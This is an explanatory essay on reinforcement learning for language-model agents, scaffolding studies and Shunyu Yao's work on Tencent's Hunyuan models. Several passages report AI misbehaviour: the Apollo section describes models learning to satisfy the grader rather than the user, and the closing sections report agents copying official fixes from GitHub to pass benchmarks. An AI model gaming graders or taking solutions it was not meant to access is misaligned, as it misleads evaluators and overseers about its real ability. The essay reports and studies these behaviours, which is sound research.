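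Xi's agents usually improved slightly in unfamiliar environments, whereas Liu's usually got worse. One likely reason is that Liu's starting versions had already been trained in some of the test environments, so training elsewhere could undo earlier gains. The version with a round of WebShop training, for example, fell from 34.4% to 15.2% in WebShop after training in ALFWorld.

The same study tested Yao's idea that reasoning is what lets an agent use its prior in a new place. Liu and colleagues repeated the training with thoughts switched off, so that the agent issued commands directly. These are some of the success rates for the version prepared by imitation, in per cent:

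| RL in | Tested in | Before RL | After, with thoughts | After, without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | WebShop | 38.3 | 30.5 | 1.0 |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | 21.9 | 20.0 | 9.2 |
| SciWorld | ALFWorld | 21.9 | 19.8 | 6.2 |
| SciWorld | WebShop | 38.3 | 35.8 | 32.5 |
| SciWorld | Sokoban | 14.1 | 12.0 | 14.0 |
| WebShop | Sokoban | 14.1 | 9.0 | 12.5 |

After ALFWorld training, the agent with thoughts kept most of its WebShop performance, while the agent without them lost nearly all of it. The exceptions to this advantage were mostly in Sokoban, where agents trained in other environments often did better without thoughts. With the other starting version, the agent trained on Sokoban also did slightly better on WebShop without thoughts (17.2%, against 15.0% with them).

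Thoughts sometimes lowered an agent's performance in the environment where it trained. An agent trained in Sokoban without thoughts solved about 75% of its puzzles, compared with 50% for one trained with them. In ALFWorld, however, the agent trained without thoughts did less than half as well as the other. Liu and colleagues infer that an agent without thoughts learns shortcuts that work only in its training environment.

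This is the best direct evidence for Yao's account of reasoning, but it supports a weaker claim than his. Thoughts limited the damage from training in another environment, but even the agent with thoughts ended below its starting score of 38.3% in WebShop. The other agent had thoughts switched off in both training and testing, and Liu and colleagues give no starting score without thoughts. Some of the fall to 1.0% may therefore come from having to shop without thinking, rather than from training in another environment.

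The evidence gives more support to Yao's emphasis on the environment. In about half of the training runs, Liu and colleagues added irrelevant remarks, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent observed. Before RL, the agent first trained by imitation succeeded 21.9% of the time in ALFWorld. RL on WebShop lowered this to 17.0% when training had no distractions and raised it to 25.8% when it did, with the same algorithm in both cases. Realism mattered less than one might expect, as training on Sokoban's abstract puzzles harmed other skills less than training on ALFWorld's household tasks. Because they used only four environments, Liu and colleagues call their account of what makes a good training environment indicative, not conclusive.

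### From small models to large ones

By Yao's own argument, both studies have limited bearing on frontier systems. If reasoning helps only when the prior makes useful thoughts common, a model with 3 to 8 billion parameters is a poor test of the benefit. Xi's 3B and 7B models gained about the same from transfer (3.3 and 3.4 points), but both are tiny by current standards. Training in one environment also rewards any habit that happens to work there, like the BabyAI agent's reliance on a list of actions. An agent trained in hundreds of environments has less to gain from such habits.

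The evidence from larger laboratories is less direct. In 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used RL to train models on realistic situations that call for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk. The models improved on more than 80% of the 50-plus benchmarks outside the training data. Their conduct transferred broadly, but a model can be more truthful in a new setting without learning how the setting works, which Xi's agents had trouble doing.

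*River AI Recipe Boosts Terminal Agent Generalization 106%* (Voss, 2026) describes River, a training recipe for agents that work through a computer's command line. River uses carefully selected environments and rewards good intermediate steps as well as finished tasks. It more than doubled generalization on one benchmark with under 30% of the environments that an earlier recipe needed. The relative gain is hard to interpret without the raw scores, but the result fits Liu's finding that the choice of environments matters.

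### Is the algorithm trivial?

Yao's remark that the algorithm might be the most trivial part is easier to test, because researchers can hold the model and the tasks fixed and change only the training method. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU time doing so. They found that a model's score R follows an S-shaped curve as the computing power C spent on RL grows:

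R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cₘ / C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the score before RL, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. Cₘ is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A change to the method can therefore raise the ceiling, or only let the model approach the same ceiling with less compute.

Many details of the algorithm, such as how it averages and normalises the training signal, mainly affected how fast the model learned. Some choices changed the performance ceiling, so recipes that looked alike could reach different final results. The best recipe, ScaleRL, combines published techniques and adds no fundamentally new idea. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), model size mattered most, and a much larger model matched an 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL computing power. Longer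 outputs and larger batches raised the ceiling but slowed early progress, so a developer who relied on short trials could easily have rejected them.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that different algorithms also change a model in much the same way. Across eight models and seven algorithms, a single rank-1 component of the change in the weights (one column of numbers multiplied by one row) accounted for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning.

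Yao is right that the starting model matters more than the choice between known algorithms, at least for the reasoning problems in these studies. But "trivial" is too strong a word for something that took 400,000 GPU-hours to get right. Neither study tested whether some algorithms transfer better to new environments.

### Does RL add abilities or bring them out?

If the starting model matters so much, RL may only be bringing out abilities the model gained in pre-training. Yue, Chen and colleagues argued this in April 2025 in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after RL by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. The RL-trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given hundreds.

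For example, suppose a base model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 2%, and RL changes these rates to 90% and zero. The average score with one attempt rises from 11% to 45% because the model has become more reliable on the first problem. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

*ProRL*, a paper from Nvidia the following month, argued in response that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and relied too much on mathematics, which the base models already knew well. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including code and logic puzzles. On some problems, the trained model succeeded reliably while the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Training helped most on the tasks the base model had been worst at.

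The two findings are compatible if short training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do and long training on unfamiliar problems adds new abilities. Pass@k cannot fully settle whether an ability is new, because a very rare ability can look the same. A solution that the base model finds once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of appearing in 256 attempts.

If Yue and colleagues are right, priors matter even more than Yao says, because pre-training limits what RL can achieve and the recipe will fail wherever the base model lacks the needed ability. If *ProRL* is right, RL can take a model beyond its priors, but the algorithm is less trivial, because the Nvidia team needed special measures to keep such long training from stalling.

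Either way, RL needs some success to start from. In Liu's experiments, extensive RL in SciWorld did not improve Llama's performance until the model had imitated expert runs. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a group of eight contains a success less than 1% of the time, and GRPO has almost nothing to learn from. After the imitation, Llama succeeded 18% of the time, so about 80% of groups would contain a success. RL then raised Llama's success rate by another 20 points.

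*Neural Thickets* (2026) extends the case for priors by reporting that weights specialised for many different tasks lie densely around those of a pre-trained model. Its method makes random changes to the weights, keeps the changes that help and combines the resulting models' answers. If random changes can produce better models, pre-training has already supplied much of the ability these tasks need. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that RL gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of computing than pre-training does, which makes sense when a long attempt may earn only a pass or a fail.

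### Sutskever's doubt, and what varied training selects

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but who will probably have a worse career than a student who does well after 100 hours. He suspected that developers design RL environments with the benchmarks in mind because they want good scores at release.

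Sutskever's view competes with Yao's explanation of the utility problem, which blames unrealistic tests. Sutskever also blames the training. If he is right, better tests would reveal the weakness but not fix it. Xi's agents gained 41 points in the environment where they trained and 3.4 in others, a pattern that resembles the first student's. But each agent trained in only one environment, and the obvious remedy is more variety.

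Variety may spread bad habits as well as good ones. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology to track how common a trait becomes during RL. Its selection term is

change in the trait's average = Cov(w, z) / (average of w)

where z measures the trait in an output and w is the factor by which training multiplies that output's frequency. In a simulation, a trait that the reward ignored still spread when it was correlated with what the reward measured, and declined when the correlation was negative. A trait that no output displayed could not spread at all, which is the importance of priors again.

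In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, set out a framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. With 100 environments, for example, a trick that works in only one earns reward in about 1% of the training, while a habit that works in all of them can earn it throughout. Such habits include reading the instructions carefully, but also working out what the grader will reward and doing that, whether or not it is what the user wanted. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, this reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is diverse enough.

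The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI found that versions of o3 from later in an RL run sided more with their grader when they believed the grader disagreed with users or developers. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model, but did not find it. Both studies compared a model at different stages of training. A direct test of the prediction would keep the amount of training fixed and vary the number of environments.

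## Scaffolding after the essay, and Yao's work at Tencent

### SWE-agent and the plain shell

If RL teaches a model to plan and correct its own mistakes, the scaffold (the code around the model) should matter less than it did in 2023. Researchers test this by keeping the model fixed and changing only the scaffold. Yao took part in one of the first such comparisons in software engineering.

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) used SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problem reports from 12 Python repositories. The agent receives a report and the repository, changes the code, and succeeds if its version passes the tests that came with the real fix. The paper noted that language models used the Linux shell clumsily. To change a few lines of a file, a model had to rewrite the whole file or write a fiddly search-and-replace command, and the shell did not show it the result.

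Their scaffold, SWE-agent, kept ReAct's cycle of a thought followed by a command and added commands designed for a language model. The search commands listed at most 50 matches and prompted the model to narrow its query if there were more. A viewer showed 100 lines of a file at a time. An edit command replaced a range of lines and displayed the new version, and a checker rejected edits that introduced serious errors such as broken syntax. To save context space, the scaffold shortened every observation except the last five to one line.

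With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 54 of 300 tasks (18.0%), while the same model with a plain shell solved 33 (11.0%). The 95% interval for this 7-point gain is roughly 1 to 13 points, assuming the two runs are independent. The paper's headline gain of 10.7 points is larger because it compares SWE-agent with a shell agent that had no worked example in its prompt.

Most of the gain depended on the edit command. The score fell to 10.3% without it, and to 15.0% when only the error check was removed. The agent solved 15.7% of the tasks with no search tool, but 12.0% with one that showed matches one at a time, as text editors made for people do. With that tool, it often looked through every match until it ran out of money or context.

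In July 2025 the same group released mini-SWE-agent, which drops all of these commands. It is about 100 lines of Python and gives the model a shell and, in the SWE-bench team's words, "just a simple ReAct agent loop". With Claude Sonnet 4 it solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 human-checked tasks. Anthropic had reported about 70% for the same model in its own scaffold. The project's description, *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, gives 74% with Gemini 3 Pro.

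*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 97.5% on 642 harder tasks using mini-SWE-agent. The plain shell agent that solved 11% in 2024 was tested on different tasks, so the scores are not directly comparable. But mini-SWE-agent is no more elaborate than that agent, so the models must account for nearly all of the improvement.

### Swapping the scaffold and repeating the run

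Commercial coding agents have much larger scaffolds than mini-SWE-agent. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, compared two of these scaffolds with simpler ones of its own. It measured each agent's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the agent completes it half of the time. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in a ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in METR's Triframe scaffold. Before each step, Triframe collects advice and several proposed actions, uses further model calls to rate the proposals, and carries out the best one.

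METR estimated the uncertainty by resampling its results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR's versions of the commercial scaffolds were still rough, and both products are designed for a user who checks in from time to time. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, even though no user was present.

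A larger study measured how much scores vary when nothing changes. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and the open-source scaffold OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs. These are the numbers of tasks that four of the models solved among the 45 hardest in SWE-bench Verified, with repeated runs separated by commas:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
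|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| HY4-Preview (Tencent) | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |

When Tencent's model was rerun in OpenCode with nothing changed, its score rose from 21 to 24, a difference about as large as those between scaffolds. Across the seven models, switching the scaffold changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the agent with the same scaffold. Four of the models attempted 445 easier tasks, where scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2).

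DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, did clearly better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. On the easier tasks, another Qwen model did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode, apparently because OpenCode did not let it continue a response that had hit the length limit. No scaffold was best for every model. The scaffold often had a larger effect on cost, which differed by less than 10% for some models and by a factor of three or four for another. Dan and colleagues likewise found that, for open-weight models, the scaffold changed cost more than accuracy.

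### Larger effects from scaffolds

The evidence for large effects comes mostly from scaffolds adapted to a particular kind of task. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) automated this adaptation. A coding agent read the code, scores and full logs of all the earlier scaffolds, wrote a new one, and repeated the process once the new one had been run on the test tasks. A typical run tried about 60 scaffolds without changing the weights of the model inside them.

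On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% in the best scaffold from this search and 58.0% in Claude Code. The search started from a human-written scaffold that already scored 74.7%, so it added only 1.7 points. Lee and colleagues also chose the best scaffold using the same 89 tasks on which they reported its score, so part of the result may be luck or overfitting.

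Their experiments on new questions are better evidence. In text classification, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 48.6% with the new scaffold and 40.9% with the best hand-designed one. In olympiad-level mathematics, a scaffold that looked up similar solved problems raised the accuracy of five models by an average of 4.7 points. Both scaffolds helped mainly by choosing what information to give the model.

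HotpotQA, one of ReAct's original benchmarks, includes a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out* that shows why this can matter so much. In *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026), the starting scaffold repeated the question as its second search, so the model never saw the page on the producer, George Litto, in 128 attempts. A scaffold found by an automatic search looked up Litto by name instead. It found the page in 125 attempts and led to the right answer in 122.

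More often, though, a better scaffold made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes. Kim and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the measure Yue and colleagues had used to test whether RL adds new abilities. On LawBench, where the model predicts criminal charges, a new scaffold raised GPT-OSS-20B's score by 25 points with one attempt per case, putting it 16 points ahead of the larger GPT-OSS-120B in the starting scaffold. With 64 attempts, the smaller model's gain shrank to 3 points, and the larger model led 60% to 56%. On hard HotpotQA questions with 128 attempts, the new scaffolds raised Qwen3-8B's score from 71% to at most 73%, while Qwen3-32B reached 78% without them.

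*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested planning scaffolds on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in a ReAct loop and 84% in a scaffold with separate prompts for planning, acting and rating progress. These figures exclude attempts affected by a fault in Anthropic's interface, and counting those as failures halves the gap to 14 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 gained too little from the same scaffold to rule out chance.

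Two features of the experiment make the result for Opus hard to interpret. The ReAct agent had a web browser while the others had a search tool, so the difference in tools may explain some of the gap. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money, so the planning scaffold may have made up for reasoning that Opus would normally do without a scaffold.

### What training has replaced

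Tree of Thoughts used code outside the model to decide which of GPT-4's partial solutions to pursue. In coding, training has largely replaced scaffolds of this kind, since mini-SWE-agent, which leaves every decision to the model, does about as well as Claude Code. Training has replaced them less completely elsewhere. In METR's preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better with Triframe than with ReAct, while Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct. In 2026, an engineer at Anthropic turned to several cooperating agents to build whole applications, after the gains from simpler scaffolds had levelled off.

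Training has also made SWE-agent's special commands mostly unnecessary. They made it easier to do things that the shell already allowed, and newer models can use the shell directly. But however well a model reasons, it can't use a page that its searches never reach or a company's private records that nobody has given it.

Permissions also remain necessary, because stronger models find more ways to misuse what they can access. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded these runs and cut the agents off from the network.

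Because each model has different weaknesses, a scaffold can go out of date. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit. Anthropic's engineers had the scaffold clear the context from time to time, but they had to reconsider this fix with Opus 4.5.

Training can also make a model dependent on a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned on runs from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when run in another. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may benefit from training Claude inside Claude Code, although they cannot tell from their data whether it does.

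### Data, products and context at Tencent

Tencent announced Yao's appointment on 17 December 2025. According to Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2026), Yao reports to Tencent's president, Martin Lau, as chief AI scientist and also runs new departments for AI infrastructure and large language models. The large language model department develops Hunyuan, Tencent's family of models.

Yao's team rebuilt the infrastructure for both pre-training and RL. It also removed a lot of data that did not help training and focused on the quality of the rest, according to 郑 (2026) in *姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯*, a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Hunyuan team used to care a great deal about its ranking on public leaderboards, and now aims to improve users' experience.

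Yao explained this change in June 2026 in a public conversation with Dowson Tong, who heads Tencent's cloud business. Sinica Podcast published a machine translation. Yao said that benchmark questions are usually long, precise and asked once, while real users write a vague sentence or two and then follow up. His team therefore builds its evaluations from products such as the chatbot Yuanbao, applying the essay's argument for more realistic tests. Before Hunyuan's own pre-training was ready, Yao sent some of its best engineers to improve Yuanbao, partly to win the product team's trust.

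Tong said that several Tencent products had simplified their agent architecture as the models improved. Their developers now spend more time on tools, written instructions for particular tasks, and memory of each user's habits. This matches the experiments on coding, where models needed less help deciding what to do. Yao pointed out that an agent cannot order food without a food-delivery tool, but he called context the most critical factor. Since models are getting better at turning complicated input into useful output, he expects the advantage to go to whoever has the input, and Tencent has a great deal of it.

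Yao also sees scaffolding as a way to cut costs by helping a smaller model do more valuable work. He listed it alongside model architecture and long-context management, but put performance first, because a strong model that gets a task right immediately can be cheaper than a weak one.

There is some support for this. Gundlach and colleagues compared scaffolds across 18 models and found that, in the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of a general one for about a hundredth of the price. Their general scaffold made the model write Python for every action, so the saving might have been smaller with a different baseline. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) uses automatic search to adapt scaffolds to cheaper models, and found that the search needs a strong model. A cheaper model could try more scaffolds for the same money, but it diagnosed failures less well and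 produced worse results.

### Hy3 and Hy4

Hunyuan released a preview of Hy3 in April 2026 and the full version by early July. Both have 295 billion parameters, of which 21 billion are active at a time. Tencent credits the improvement to more computing power and better, more varied data in post-training, the stage that includes RL. It reports that, on questions from real logs, Hy3 made half as many common-sense errors as the preview and less than half as many false statements. Tencent ran these evaluations itself, so outsiders cannot repeat them.

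Hy4 followed in November, with about 700 billion parameters. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* reports that Yao and the team answered questions about it on Reddit on 21 November. They said post-training could still improve Hy4 considerably, that they were investing heavily in large-scale RL, and that the next model would be much bigger. These plans apply the recipe from Yao's essay at a larger scale.

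One user pointed out that Hy4 sometimes takes too long to answer. The team called overlong reasoning a known result of aiming for maximum intelligence, and the hardest behaviour to fix in post-training. A cheaper version, Hy4 flash, learned from Hy4 and was then trained with RL to shorten its reasoning. In the essay, Yao praised reasoning for letting an agent spend more computation on some decisions than on others, but Hy4 evidently still spends too much on some of them.

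The Hunyuan team said it did not publish scores on common benchmarks, including SWE-bench, because they were saturated, and that it used harder ones such as Agents' Last Exam. Many SWE-bench tasks are saturated, but models' scores still differ on the hardest 45. In Liu and Han's runs, HY4-Preview solved an average of 53% of these, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved more than 80%. Outsiders can still use an old benchmark to compare a model with its rivals, which they cannot do with internal evaluations.

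### The utility problem in 2026

Yao's explanation of the utility problem has broadened since the essay, which suggested that unrealistic tests might be to blame. In January 2026 he said that the bottleneck is often the environment in which companies use AI, and people's ability to use it, rather than the models (Yu, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI researcher makes first public appearance since joining Tencent*). He argued that wider use of existing models could create a lot of economic value even if the models stopped improving. In June he compared AI to the personal computer in the 1970s (Deng, 2026, *Tencent's AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a 'long-term game'*).

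Yao still saw value in better models. At the same event, he said that a more capable model usually makes people in businesses more productive, although many consumers notice little improvement over a year. Yu writes that Yao therefore expects the gap between the best models and slightly weaker ones to keep widening in the business market. He also stressed education, because people who know how to use AI tools are replacing those who do not.

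Coding shows how far AI has come on tasks that a program can check. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the benchmark from Dan and colleagues. To make the tasks trustworthy, the team repaired or discarded 480 of the original 731, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review. Before the team cut off network access, one leading model copied official solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. Once the team blocked GitHub, it solved only 237 of those 351.

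Work is harder to score when no program can check it. The Hunyuan team named creative writing and readability as priorities for improving Hy4, according to Yicai Global, and neither has a set of tests to pass, as a code fix does. In the June conversation that Sinica Podcast published, Yao said that developers easily overfit to leaderboards, and that Tencent releases preview models partly to find basic flaws that leaderboards miss.

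The copied solutions support Yao's complaint that benchmark scores are a poor guide to usefulness. They do not show how much of the utility problem comes from the models and how much from the companies that use them. Yu's report gives no figures to support Yao's claim in January that models are often not the bottleneck. A benchmark of separate tasks cannot test that claim, but comparing companies that use the same model in different ways would help.
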